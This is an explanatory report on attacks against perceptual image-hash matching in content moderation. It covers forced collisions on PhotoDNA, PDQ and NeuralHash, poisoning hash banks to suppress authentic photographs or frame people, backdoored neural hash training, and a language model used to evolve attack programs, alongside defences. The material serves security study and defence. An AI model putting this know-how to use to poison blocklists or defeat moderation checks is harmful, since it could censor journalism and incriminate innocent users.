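Zhang and colleagues cut the time for a PhotoDNA match from four hours to half an hour and needed no graphics card, but their pictures were more heavily distorted. They measured this trade-off on PDQ. When they spent about 45 minutes on a picture instead of four minutes, its score fell from 0.42 to 0.29 on a measure designed to reflect how different two pictures look to people, where 0 means no difference.

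The largest change came when Deryck and colleagues worked out a mathematical description of PhotoDNA, which they call Alleged PhotoDNA. It gave the same hashes as the real function on a large database of test images. Prokos and colleagues had assumed that nobody could apply calculus to PhotoDNA directly, so they estimated the effect of each change by trial and error. Deryck and colleagues found that the function is differentiable and consists of linear pieces, within each of which the hash changes in proportion to the pixels. An attacker can therefore calculate the necessary changes. Their method also produces exact matches, whereas earlier work on PhotoDNA aimed only for hashes within a threshold.

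The researchers ran the attacks against an extracted copy of PhotoDNA as well as their own description of it. That copy is several years old, and Microsoft could have changed PhotoDNA since. However, CyberInsider, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the current version.

One machine can prepare six pictures a day if each takes four hours, or 1,440 if each takes a minute. Speed is especially important for suppressing news, because the attack affects only people who share the altered copy. If altering a photograph of a shooting takes four hours, the genuine version will already have spread, whereas an attacker who needs a minute can post the altered version almost as soon as the original appears.

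Deryck and colleagues conclude that it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them a doctored picture. Their experiments show only that the software would report a match, not that the picture would fool a human reviewer.

### Attack programs improved by a language model

The earlier gains came from methods that researchers devised themselves. Krylov and colleagues automated part of that work with an evolutionary search. It uses a language model to propose changes to attack programs, and it keeps the best versions. They scored each program on how many matches it produced, how many hashes it computed and how much it distorted the pictures.

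The evolved programs improved this combined score over the best starting program by 41.2 percent for NeuralHash, 38.3 percent for PDQ, 34.0 percent for pHash and 8.1 percent for PhotoDNA. These figures are not success rates, because a program can improve its score by computing fewer hashes or causing less damage without producing more matches.

The test was also small, with 30 pairs of pictures. It matters mainly because the evolved programs worked without information about the hash functions' internals, and because the model did some work that had previously required specialists. The researchers say their results reveal weaknesses in content-moderation pipelines, but they attacked only the hash functions, which are one stage of such a pipeline. They call for hashes whose robustness can be proved.

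### How close counts as a match

An attack that succeeds at a loose threshold may fail at a strict one. Prokos et al. and Zhang et al. both based their thresholds on the closest pair among 157 unrelated photographs. For PDQ, that pair's hashes differed in 92 of 256 bits, so Prokos et al. counted differences of up to 90 bits as a match, and Zhang et al. counted differences of up to 92.

The recommended threshold for PDQ is 31 bits. If PDQ codes were random, about one pair of unrelated pictures in a million would be within 90 bits of each other. A typical innocent upload would match about one entry by chance in a bank of a million. No platform could work with such a threshold, so the table's perfect scores against PDQ describe a system that nobody would run on a large bank.

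With more computing time, Prokos and colleagues altered every picture until its PDQ hash matched the target exactly, but this added heavy visual noise. In one example, the hash distance fell from 88 to 38 and then to 0, and the picture deteriorated badly along the way. An attacker can therefore force a PDQ match at a realistic threshold, but the result may look too damaged for people to want to share. As Prokos and colleagues observe, PDQ resists this attack better than PhotoDNA does.

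For PhotoDNA, the two teams added up the differences between the 144 values, whereas Steinebach and others use Euclidean distance. The Euclidean distance is always at least a twelfth of the sum, so the threshold of 1,800 that Prokos and colleagues used corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 150 or more. A picture that only just passed their test could therefore fail at the threshold of 150 to 175 that Steinebach recommended.

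Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 3,855 in their main PhotoDNA test, although Prokos and colleagues had found that the closest two photographs in the same collection were 1,809 apart. Both figures are sums of the absolute differences between two hashes. A sum of 3,855 means a Euclidean distance of at least 321, well beyond the 225 at which Steinebach began to see false matches between similar photographs. The result in the table comes from a separate comparison by Zhang and colleagues at a more realistic threshold of 1,800.

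A stricter threshold does not protect PhotoDNA, however. Prokos and colleagues altered one picture to within a summed distance of 342 from its target hash with little visible damage, and Deryck and colleagues produced exact matches, which would count as matches at any threshold.

### Evidence that the hashes resist attack

Madden and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the other teams. They focused on evasion and reconstruction, but also tried to alter 100 pictures to match chosen hashes. They used six variants of black-box attack on each of PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, and every attempt failed.

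They set three limits they considered realistic. The attacker could compute no more than about 5,000 hashes per picture, could distort the picture only slightly, and had to produce a hash that differed from the target's in at most 10 percent of its bits. They criticise Prokos and colleagues for ignoring such limits. By their count, that team computed about two million hashes per picture for PhotoDNA and 600,000 for PDQ, and distorted the pictures two to four times more than the new limit allowed.

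Madden and colleagues also explain why the attacks fail. A very small edit often changes no bits of the hash, while a slightly larger one changes several, seemingly at random. An attacker working by trial and error therefore can't reliably tell which edits help, and the search stalls. This qualifies the principle that a tolerant hash is easy to steer, because the hash changes gradually overall but abruptly in response to small edits.

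The criticism of the PDQ results is well founded. Ten percent of 256 bits is about 26 bits, close to the recommended threshold of 31, and neither Prokos and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues reports a clean-looking match that close.

The 10 percent limit is a poor test for PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues counted differing bits, but a PhotoDNA hash is a list of numbers, and changing one of them from 127 to 128 changes all eight of its bits. In their experiments, resizing a picture changed more than 10 percent of the bits in its PhotoDNA hash in 99 percent of cases. A platform that applied their limit would miss nearly every resized copy, while Steinebach's threshold catches about 99 percent of them. Some of the attacks they recorded as failures might have counted as matches in practice, but it is impossible to tell how many from their figures.

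The limit of 5,000 hashes is harder to defend, because an attacker can compute as many as time allows on their own computer. Facebook has published PDQ, and outsiders have extracted NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. The limit would constrain an attacker who had to send every attempt to someone else's server. Madden and colleagues say that slow software restricted how many hashes they could compute, so the number partly reflects their own setup.

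They left out white-box attacks on the grounds that the hash functions are proprietary. PDQ never was, and since the work of Deryck and colleagues, being proprietary gives PhotoDNA little protection. An attacker who can calculate how each change affects the hash doesn't need noisy trial and error, and so avoids the obstacle that Madden and colleagues identified. Struppek and colleagues had already shown this for NeuralHash.

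Madden and colleagues' findings therefore apply to an outsider with few attempts and no knowledge of the function. They matter most for PDQ, because all the attacks on it in the table were black-box. PDQ's design is public, so someone could attempt a white-box attack, but these experiments do not show how much visible damage that would cause at a threshold of 31.

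## Getting an authentic picture onto a blocklist

In bank poisoning, an attacker gets a hash bank to include an entry that matches legitimate images. The platform may then act on every copy of an authentic photograph, including copies posted before the entry existed. An attacker who instead alters a photograph to match a forbidden image's hash can suppress only the altered copies.

Such an entry can be the authentic picture itself, which reviewers have wrongly judged to break a rule. This is a misjudged entry. A crafted entry is a picture that really does appear to break a rule, altered so that its hash matches that of the authentic picture. Let A be the authentic photograph and F a forbidden image. The attacker needs a picture F′ that still looks like F and satisfies

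comp(H(F′), H(A)) ≤ Δ.

A person who looks at F′ recognises forbidden material, while the matching software treats A as a copy of it.

### Corrupting the list or the function

Some research on "poisoning" image hashes covers a different attack, which corrupts the hash function rather than the blocklist. It applies to hash functions that a neural network learns from example pictures.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *BadHash*, generated training pictures that look natural and carry correct labels but contain an invisible trigger. A network trained partly on these pictures hashes ordinary images normally, but gives pictures that contain a trigger hashes close to those of a category the attacker has chosen. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, used no trigger. Their poisoned training pictures make the network confuse one particular unaltered picture with images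 from another category. The researchers assume that the attacker can supply only a small share of the training data, such as less than 1 percent, and report success rates above 70 percent.

Both teams studied image search, where a system returns the pictures closest to a query. The same corruption could in principle make an authentic picture match a bank, but it hardly applies to the functions that platforms are known to use. PDQ and PhotoDNA aren't trained on examples, so there is no training data to poison. NeuralHash is, but an attacker would have had to get pictures into Apple's training data before Apple finished the network. Although platforms continue to add entries to their banks, *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* points out that they tend to keep the same function, because a new one would require them to recompute the whole bank, and they may no longer have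 the original images.

The repairs differ too. A platform can delete a bad entry, but it would have to retrain a corrupted function and hash everything again.

### The published scenarios

*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, by Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, then at Facebook's AI division, describes an attacker who slightly alters an image that would normally go into a bank so that it has the same hash as a harmless image. Once a person or an automatic process adds the altered image to the bank, the platform wrongly removes or flags all live copies of the harmless one.

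They tested whether such pictures can be made, using photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each function, they tried 1,000 pairs of pictures from different categories and 1,000 from the same category, and counted only identical hashes as successes. The attacker had white-box access. Three of the functions compute a hash directly from the pattern of brightness, while the others start from an image-recognition network.

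| 256-bit hash | Type | Exact matches | Structural similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | Direct | 100% | 0.76 |
| dHash | Direct | 97.0% | Not reported |
| pHash | Direct | 97.3% | Not reported |
| AlexNet | Network | 94.1% | 0.61 |
| ResNet, three sizes | Network | 100% | 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | Network | 95.7% | 0.62 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | Network | 100% | 0.63 |

Chance cannot explain these results, because unaltered pictures shared a hash in at most 0.2 percent of cases. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer call the changes minuscule, but the altered pictures' similarity scores are far below the 0.96 that Struppek and colleagues later measured on NeuralHash. Faint noise that people hardly notice can lower the score, so we can't tell from the scores alone how damaged the pictures looked.

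The attack depends heavily on knowing what kind of hash function the platform uses. Altered pictures often also matched under related functions, such as two built on the same type of network, but they rarely did so when moved from a direct hash to a network-based one or vice versa. The alterations that carried over best to related functions were also the largest. With network-based hashes, they tended to turn the forbidden picture into a likeness of the target, so a reviewer would no longer see anything to ban.

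Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer conclude that a platform can guarantee its security only by keeping its hashing algorithm private. They did not test PDQ, the algorithm Facebook had published the year before their paper.

Prokos and colleagues call this manoeuvre a censorship attack. Their attacker knows the hash of a legitimate picture and can get an illicit-looking image with the same hash into the database. Anyone who then sends the legitimate picture triggers a match. In one variant, the attacker wants to frame a particular person and chooses a picture that person is likely to send, perhaps a meme the attacker has sent them. In another, the attacker receives the match reports and learns who is sharing the picture.

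Both teams tested only the hash functions, using harmless pictures. Neither tried to get an entry into a working bank, and neither reports anyone else doing so deliberately. Such an attack would be hard to recognise from outside because the banks are secret and a malicious entry could look like an ordinary mistake.

### What the attack depends on

For bank poisoning to suppress an authentic picture, four things must be true:

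1. The operator of the bank accepts the entry.
2. The hash of the entry matches that of the authentic picture.
3. The platform acts on the match without anyone comparing the two pictures.
4. The entry stays in the bank long enough to do harm.

The experiments support the claim about matching hashes. Evidence for the rest comes mainly from accidents, above all the Colombian police cartoon, a misjudged entry that nobody has shown to be an attack. The case is good evidence of what a platform does with a bad entry, but weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could add one on purpose.

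### Getting past the reviewers

Meta described its two-reviewer rule to the Oversight Board as a guardrail against mistakes, but the cartoon was still added to the blocklist, and Meta attributed the error to a human reviewer. Requiring two reviewers to agree can therefore fail to keep out even a picture that breaks no rules.

The value of a second opinion depends partly on whether it is independent. For *Beyond Accuracy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Rottier (2025) interviewed organisations that maintain hash databases of child abuse and terrorist material. Some let one person decide what goes in, while others require three. Rottier also had two raters from the Dutch National Police classify 2,031 real, potentially illegal items. The raters agreed on 89.4 percent of items when they could not see earlier votes and 97.1 percent when they could.

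The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A rater who sees a colleague's vote may notice something they had missed or may just go along with it, and Rottier found that the order of voting was associated with how often the raters agreed. Many of the disagreements concerned the age of the person shown or whether a picture belonged to a known series of abuse images. Those questions do not arise for a political cartoon, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often reviewers misjudge one. They do suggest that a second reviewer who sees the first vote is a weaker safeguard than one who doesn't. The Board did not report which arrangement Meta used.

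Reviewers check whether a picture breaks a rule, and a crafted entry appears to break one, so even several careful reviewers would approve it for the blocklist. Better training or more votes would have helped with the cartoon, but they do not address this attack. Prokos and colleagues do note that a garbled picture would not get past the people who curate a database. None of the experiments tested how much visible damage those people would tolerate, or whether they would notice the alteration.

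Someone with influence over the bank would not need a crafted picture. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group in Washington, asked in a comment to the Board whether content that governments report to Meta can enter its banks, and whether the Colombian government had played any part in the cartoon's removal. The question was reasonable, since Colombian authorities had asked platforms to take down other material linked to dissident groups. In its ruling four months later, the Board reported Meta's explanation that a reviewer had made a mistake and did not mention a government request.

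Attackers might also get a picture onto a blocklist through a platform's employees or contractors. Prokos and colleagues call moderation staff, including those at outside contractors, an ideal access point for sophisticated attackers. They cite the former Twitter employees whom US prosecutors charged in 2019 with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. That case concerned spying on the kingdom's critics. It shows that a state may recruit platform employees, but not that anyone has used one to alter a hash bank.

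### Matching the authentic picture

An authentic picture that is misjudged and added to the bank will match, because the bank contains the picture itself. A crafted entry requires a second preimage, which is a different image whose hash matches the authentic picture's. Researchers have produced second preimages for PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, but the published PDQ examples are badly damaged at realistic matching thresholds.

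Keeping the bank secret gives no protection against bank poisoning, because the attacker needs only the hash of the authentic picture. Anyone who has the picture and a working copy of the hash function can compute it. By contrast, an attacker who wants to disguise a harmless picture as a forbidden one needs a hash from the bank.

The closeness of the match determines how many copies the entry catches. Copies of a news photograph differ slightly, because services compress and resize them. Suppose that the unrelated picture in the earlier 16-bit example is a photograph of a protest, and that the threshold is again 3:

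```
Protest photograph            0010 0111 1010 0110
Compressed copy               0010 0101 1010 0111

Entry with an identical hash  0010 0111 1010 0110
Entry at the threshold        1010 0111 1000 1110
```

The compressed copy is at a distance of 2 from the original, and so also from the entry with the identical hash, which it matches. The other entry is at a distance of 3 from the original, which is just close enough to match, but 5 from the copy, which is too far. An entry that barely matches the original may therefore miss many of the copies in circulation, while an entry with an identical hash matches every copy that the platform would recognise as the same photograph. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer required identical hashes, so their success rates apply to the more damaging case.

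The attack takes time, because an attacker can craft a matching entry only after the photograph exists, and reviewers must then see and approve the entry. This delay is a handicap in the first hours after an event, when suppression may matter most. It matters less for pictures that stay important, such as evidence of a killing that a court has yet to examine. Some banks also search old posts, so the attacker can still reach copies that have been online for a long time, as the Colombian cartoon had been.

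### Acting without a comparison

Anyone who saw the authentic picture beside the crafted entry would immediately notice that they were different, so the attack works only where nobody compares them before the platform acts. This happened in the Colombian case, where Meta's system removed the cartoon automatically. When the Center for Democracy & Technology wrote its comment, it did not know whether Meta ever removed matched content without human review.

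Human reviewers checked the removals afterwards, when users appealed. Nearly all the users who appealed won, so reviewers usually recognised the mistake. But in the case that reached the Board, Meta kept the post down on appeal and changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organisations to its policy on incitement to violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

A match can also influence the reviewer. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that moderators may judge a post more harshly if they know it matches banked material, and Meta told the Board that its banks can guide reviewers. Rottier's experiment offers some indirect support for this worry, although the police raters saw their colleagues' votes rather than a matching system's output. The successful Colombian appeals suggest that a match doesn't always sway reviewers, at least when the image is a plainly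 harmless cartoon.

Prokos and colleagues developed their scenario for encrypted messaging, where the provider cannot normally see what people send. Several proposals would add hash matching to these services so that matches are reported while other messages stay private. Prokos and colleagues argue that a false match does harm even if staff review the picture before anyone calls the police, as defenders of the proposals suggest, because the review exposes a picture that encryption is supposed to hide from the provider. They add that a service might block matching files without telling the provider, so nobody would compare the pictures.

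### How long a bad entry lasts

A bad entry keeps causing wrongful removals until somebody deletes it. Meta had two alarms for the bank that held the cartoon. One goes off when a bank contains content that is going viral, and the other when many people successfully appeal removals based on the same entry. The appeals triggered an alert, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta told the Board that some delay was to be expected, but did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

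The software had therefore detected the problem, but people failed to respond properly. The Board was unsure whether the engineers had even alerted the staff who could re-examine the cartoon. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the remaining posts and reversed the strikes and account limits that had come with the removals.

The Board made three recommendations, and Meta replied in November 2022. Meta's public table of its responses, *Oversight Board recommendations*, gives the status of all three recommendations as of June 2026.

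| The Board's recommendation | Meta's response | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess entries that draw many appeals and many successful ones | Implementing in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging an entry and removing it | Implementing in part | In progress |
| Publish error rates for mistaken entries, policy by policy | No further action | No further updates |

"Complete" here means that Meta has finished what it agreed to do, which was less than the Board asked for. The Board wanted public confirmation that reassessment was active for every bank that targets forbidden content. Meta promised a gradual approach, because different teams run the banks and some were further along than others.

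Meta's account of its plans, last updated in June 2023, describes several measures that would have helped in the Colombian case. An "appeals circuit breaker" suspends a group of matches so that staff can review the content again after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Since almost all the appeals over the cartoon succeeded, they would presumably have triggered it early. Staff can also move a harmless picture to an "ignore" bank, which holds permitted images. By August 2025, the Board was referring to a system Meta had built to flag spikes in wrongful removals, and asking for something similar for banned symbols.

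These measures are slow and rely largely on appeals, which people whose posts disappear do not always file. Meta says that, for some established banks, its teams identify content with a high appeal rate within 48 hours, for possible review and removal. That is much faster than a month, but it covers only the first step, and the mistaken labels on the Lagos photographs did their damage in about a day.

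A crafted entry would also be harder to correct than the cartoon was. Anyone who re-examined the cartoon could see that it didn't belong in the bank, but a crafted entry viewed on its own would show forbidden material, so a reviewer might put it back. Reviewers would have to look at the entry together with the posts it had matched. In its response, Meta mentioned a tool in development to make the relevant distinction, between errors from the matching algorithm and errors from a reviewer's bad entry. An "ignore" bank would not fully solve the problem either, because protecting a picture by its hash also lets through any other picture with the same hash.

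Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying they could confuse readers because a later stage of enforcement may correct an earlier mistake. This is a fair point about any single figure, but without error rates outsiders can't tell whether the Colombian case was unusual. The Center for Democracy & Technology found one indication of scale in Meta's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2022, in which the company said it had restored more than 413,000 items after a bug in its media-matching technology. That figure counts restored posts, so the group misread it when it asked how over 400,000 items had entered the bank by mistake. A single bad entry can bring down thousands of posts, and a software bug can do so without any bad entry.

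### Lists that companies share

A bank that serves one company can suppress a picture only on that company's services, but some lists serve many companies. The three best-known shared lists differ in what they accept and who checks it.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) limits its list by subject. In 2021, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the list covered material connected with people and organisations under United Nations sanctions, and with certain attacks that the perpetrators had streamed live. It held 2.3 million hashes of about 320,000 images and videos, or roughly seven for each item, so withdrawing one item may mean deleting several hashes. GIFCT has since re-examined its criteria, and announced in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* that it would spend 2025 carrying out recommendations on transparency and accuracy from START, an American research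 consortium on terrorism.

A narrow scope keeps out pictures like the Colombian cartoon, which the Center for Democracy & Technology thought unlikely to qualify. It does less to protect genuine footage of an attack, which may belong on the list because supporters circulate it as propaganda. A journalist or human rights investigator may need to post the same recording, so even when reviewers follow the list's rules in approving an entry, the match can still suppress authentic reporting.

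Rottier names NCMEC among the organisations that use triple verification for child abuse images. Three reviewers must confirm that an image is illegal before its hash goes on the list. Rottier found most earlier accounts of the procedure too general to show whether the reviewers work one after another or at the same time, or what happens when they disagree. Using three reviewers also exposes more people to distressing material.

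StopNCII, a service for adults whose intimate pictures someone has shared or threatened to share, computes the hash on the person's own device and never receives the picture. This protects people who have good reason not to send the image to anyone. But it also means the service can't inspect an image before adding its hash to the list, so the platform that finds a match has to check the image.

Sharing hashes could spread a mistake to other companies, depending on how each one uses the list. A company that reviews matching posts before acting can catch the error, while one that deletes every match will repeat it. The Colombian case doesn't show whether this happens, since there is no indication that Meta shared the cartoon's hash. The Center for Democracy & Technology could not establish whether Meta kept the GIFCT hashes in the same bank as its own.

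Correcting a shared entry is harder than correcting a private one. A company that receives only the hash can't tell from it whether the entry is sound, misjudged or crafted. The company can see that the posts it is removing look harmless and stop using the hash, but other companies will keep using it unless the company tells them or the organisation that runs the list.

That problem came up at an October 2025 meeting of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups. The group's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) reports that participants wanted ways to challenge wrongful removals and to contest and revise flagged entries. They were also concerned about governments seeking access to the lists or pressing for broader use of them. They worried particularly about smaller platforms, which have fewer staff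 to review material that matches a shared entry. One participant nevertheless thought that not using such lists would probably put human rights at greater risk, particularly where the lists help to protect children and prevent violence.

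## Hardening the hash and checking the match

Bank poisoning works only if the operator accepts the attacker's entry, its hash matches the authentic picture's, nobody compares the two, and the entry stays in the bank for long enough. A defence needs to prevent only one of these. Measures like Meta's appeals circuit breaker reduce the time a bad entry stays in the bank. Researchers have mostly tried to prevent the false match by changing the hash function, while companies have relied on secrecy and on checks before and after a match.

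### Certified hashes

Researchers usually test a hash function by attacking it, so a better attack can overturn their results. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. They trained neural networks to reproduce the hashes of existing functions such as PhotoDNA and PDQ. The training penalised a network whenever a small change to a picture could move the picture's hash too far or bring it too close to the hash of a different picture.

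Let f be the trained hash function, D the distance between two hashes and Δ the match threshold. Let δ be any change to a picture that alters no colour value by more than a limit ε. For two different pictures x and y, the aim is to prove that every such change satisfies

D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ Δ (no evasion)

D(f(y), f(x + δ)) > Δ (no collision).

The no-collision guarantee is the one that matters for suppression, because it would stop an attacker from slightly altering a forbidden image x so that its hash matches that of an authentic photograph y.

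There are too many possible changes to test one by one, so the proof tracks a range of values through the network. Suppose an input can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. One layer multiplies it by 2, which gives −2 to 4, and replaces negative results with 0, which leaves 0 to 4. If the remaining layers multiply by 3 and then by 4, the output must lie between 0 and 48 for any input the attacker chooses in the original range. Evasion within that input range is impossible if the resulting range of hashes stays within the match threshold of the original hash. The proof fails if the range extends beyond the threshold, but there may still be no attack that works.

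With ε set at 8 of the 255 brightness levels, Yang and colleagues proved that none of their test photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels, could evade a match. The paper gives no such proof against collisions between photographs. Ruling out collisions meant working backwards from a hash to all the pictures that could produce it, which took too much computation for large networks. The researchers did this only for a small network that hashes handwritten digits, and reached a certified no-collision rate of 95 percent. That rate covers only collisions among the digits in the test set, and only pictures within 96 brightness levels of a digit.

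They also attacked the networks directly, and allowed larger changes than the certificate covers:

| Training method | Forced matches, photographs | Forced matches, digits | Certified no-collision rate, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 22% | 57% | 0% |
| CertPHash | 19% | 21% | 95% |

In adversarial training, an older method, researchers attack the network while training it so that it learns to resist those attacks. On photographs, this worked almost as well as CertPHash, but it gives no guarantee against attacks the researchers didn't try. *DINOHash* (Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, 2025) is a perceptual hash hardened this way. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked it with full knowledge of how it works and evaded a match every time.

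An attacker has no reason to stay within the certified limit. In the direct attacks on photographs, the largest change to any colour value averaged about 25 levels, three times the limit. Bank poisoning allows changes this large because reviewers only have to recognise an entry as forbidden to approve it. In another test, Yang and colleagues tried to alter ordinary portraits to match the nearest of 6,000 explicit images. Against the hardened network, no attempt succeeded with changes of up to 8 levels and almost none did with up to 16, but 21 percent succeeded with up to 32.

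### The cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues report that the hardened hash is more accurate than the functions it imitates. CertPHash averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ, on a scale where 1 means that a function always places altered copies closer together than unrelated pictures and 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, they had trained CertPHash on rotated, cropped and recompressed pictures, which helps on a test of such changes. They also got this score with a version hardened against changes of only one brightness level. Hardening against 8 levels slightly increased the false matches. Training took about five times as long as for an ordinary network, but computing a hash takes no longer.

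Later tests were much less favourable. Sun and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated photographs and counted a match when the hashes differed in at most a fifth of their bits. CertPHash's PhotoDNA version matched 5.9 percent of the pairs, and its PDQ version matched all of them. At a rate of 5.9 percent, an upload would falsely match about 59,000 entries in a bank of a million.

These results may partly reflect the settings. Sun and colleagues used the same threshold for all eight hashes they tested, although PhotoDNA's hash is a list of numbers rather than a string of bits. Yang and colleagues had reported certificates for their PDQ version only on handwritten digits, so it may never have been suitable for photographs.

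Jiang, Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness by another method in *RD-PHash*. They measured how evenly each bit splits between 0 and 1 across 1,000 photographs, on a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 is a bit that never changes. PDQ averaged 1.00, while two CertPHash versions of it averaged 0.50 and 0.43. A bit that has the same value in 91 percent of pictures would score about 0.43. If every bit were like that, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 41 of the 256 bits, compared with 128 for PDQ. The test that Sun and colleagues ran set the threshold for a match at a fifth of the bits, or about 51, so most unrelated pairs would match.

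A certificate against evasion does not show that a hash protects authentic pictures, because a function that gave every picture the same code would be impossible to evade and would match everything. Sun and colleagues' defence, DualShield, adds random noise to both pictures, repeats the comparison thousands of times and takes the majority result. They evaluated its certificate only against evasion. The certificate also covers only very small changes, less than a tenth of a brightness level per colour value if spread evenly over the picture.

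Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler repair for PDQ. Many of its bits are easy to flip because the corresponding wave's strength is close to the median. They mix the waves in fixed proportions before computing the bits, so that fewer strengths fall near the median. This reduced the number of bits an attack could flip by up to 71 percent, and the bits remained evenly split. They tested only attacks that flip as many bits as possible, reasoning that reaching a chosen hash is harder still. This is plausible, but they did not measure how well the repair prevents forced matches.

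### Two unlike hashes

A platform can also require a match under two hash functions. A crafted entry still looks like a forbidden image, so a second function of a different kind will usually give it a code close to that image's code. The authentic photograph then matches the entry under only one function, so the platform takes no action.

*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, by Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, recommends pairing a function that computes the hash directly from brightness with one based on a neural network. They found that pictures altered to match under one kind rarely matched under the other, and they consider pairing more practical than keeping the hash function secret. But they altered each picture to fool only one function, so the result doesn't show how well a pair would resist an attacker who knew both and tried to fool them together.

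A platform that requires two hash functions to match misses every copy that either function misses. It also needs both hashes for every entry in its bank, including entries whose original images it no longer has or never received.

### Keeping the algorithm and the bank secret

An attacker who cannot compute a hash has no way to tell whether an altered picture matches. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer therefore advise withholding even general details of a hash function, such as its training data. PhotoDNA's secrecy hindered researchers until the function leaked.

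NeuralHash was also exposed in August 2021, when a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it from iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system version already in use. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple seemed never to have considered how adversaries would treat the system as a whole. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a private algorithm on its servers would check the matches.

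Apple could hardly have relied on keeping NeuralHash secret, because it had invited researchers to inspect the code on its devices. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the computer security blog Educated Guesswork, notes that serious efforts to conceal the function would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. A function that runs only on a company's servers is easier to protect. Prokos and colleagues report that the terms of Microsoft's cloud version of PhotoDNA restrict access to the algorithm, the databases and also the scan results, which an attacker could use as feedback.

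Keeping the hash bank secret does not stop an attacker from poisoning it, because the attacker needs only the hash of the authentic picture. Secrecy also hides bad entries, so a journalist whose photograph keeps disappearing can't look up the entry responsible.

### Testing entries and matches

Before a new entry takes effect, an operator can compare its hash with the hashes of known legitimate pictures, such as those in news agencies' archives. If it matches one, a person can look at the two pictures side by side, and a crafted entry will be obvious. This check is aimed at the first condition, that the operator accepts the entry. Apple made this kind of comparison in its trial on 100 million ordinary photographs, but to measure the error rate rather than to screen individual entries.

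The test works only if the collection contains the authentic picture or something close to it. News archives lack most eyewitness pictures in the first hours after an event. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, showed that poisoned entries can even match photographs that nobody has taken yet. The attacker in their study is a government or malicious insider who wants to see the pictures people take at a particular place, and who can photograph the place in advance and submit images for the bank. The researchers poisoned 5 percent of a test database and achieved what they call a surveillance rate of more than 40 percent.

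An attacker therefore doesn't always have to wait for a photograph before crafting an entry to match it. If the target is a well-known square where protests take place, the attacker can prepare in advance. But 5 percent of a bank of a million is 50,000 entries, which would be hard to submit unnoticed, and ordinary photographs of the same square might expose some of them. Hooda and colleagues also found that the better a system recognises altered copies of illegal material, the more useful it is for this kind of surveillance.

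After a match, a second model can check the picture. In August 2021, Roboflow tried this with CLIP, an OpenAI network that relates pictures to words, on one of the first pairs of pictures made to collide under NeuralHash. CLIP easily told the two apart, associating the photograph of a dog with words such as "dog" and the artificial image with "generated" and "computed". Roboflow tested only this pair, and nobody had designed the artificial image to fool CLIP.

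Such a model can at least partly replace the missing human comparison. If it compares the upload with the banked image, somebody must hold that image or a detailed description of it, and companies that receive only hashes don't. If it judges the upload alone, it doesn't need access to the bank, but it has to recognise forbidden material by itself. That is feasible when a photograph of a meal has matched an abuse image, but much harder when the bank contains propaganda and the upload shows an armed crowd.

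### Apple's layered design

Apple combined several of these measures in its 2021 plan. Its engineers assumed that the lists it received might contain harmless images, whether through error or because somebody had coerced a child safety organisation. They described a series of safeguards, each of which would still work if an earlier one failed:

| Safeguard | What it is meant to stop | What could defeat it |
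|---|---|---|
| Apple uses a hash only if organisations under two different governments supply it | An entry planted by one organisation or government | Two organisations that make the same mistake or copy each other's entries |
| Every user gets the same database, and auditors can check how Apple built it | A special list aimed at particular people | A bad entry that both organisations supplied, since the audit does not cover the images |
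| Apple can see nothing until an account has about 30 matches | Action based on a few false matches | Dozens of altered pictures sent to one person |
| A second hash on Apple's servers checks the matches | Pictures altered to match under NeuralHash | A second hash that fails on the same pictures |
| A person confirms that the pictures show child abuse | Reports about harmless pictures | Overwork, error or coercion |

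The rule about two governments is a strong protection against political pressure. If a state forced its own child safety organisation to list a protest photograph, the listing would have no effect unless an organisation under another government listed it too. The protection fails if one organisation adopts the other's list without judging the images itself, because a single bad decision then satisfies the rule.

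In Apple's design, the 30-match rule would protect both people and pictures, though it protects people better. If 100,000 people each stored one poisoned protest photograph, each account would have one match and nothing would happen. A photographer who took 40 similar shots of the protest could still cross the threshold. Pictures have no such protection on a platform that removes posts one at a time, because one match is enough to take a picture down. Under the rule, Apple also would not have learned of anyone with fewer than 30 known abuse images.

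How much the second hash adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. The post on Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second function that only scrambles NeuralHash's output with a cryptographic hash. Its codes would look different, but any two pictures that share a NeuralHash code would also share a scrambled one, so the second check would reject no false matches. The author suspected that Apple's second function was built much like NeuralHash, and suggested that Apple publish figures on how often the two fail together. Apple dropped the plan, so these layers were never tested against real attackers.

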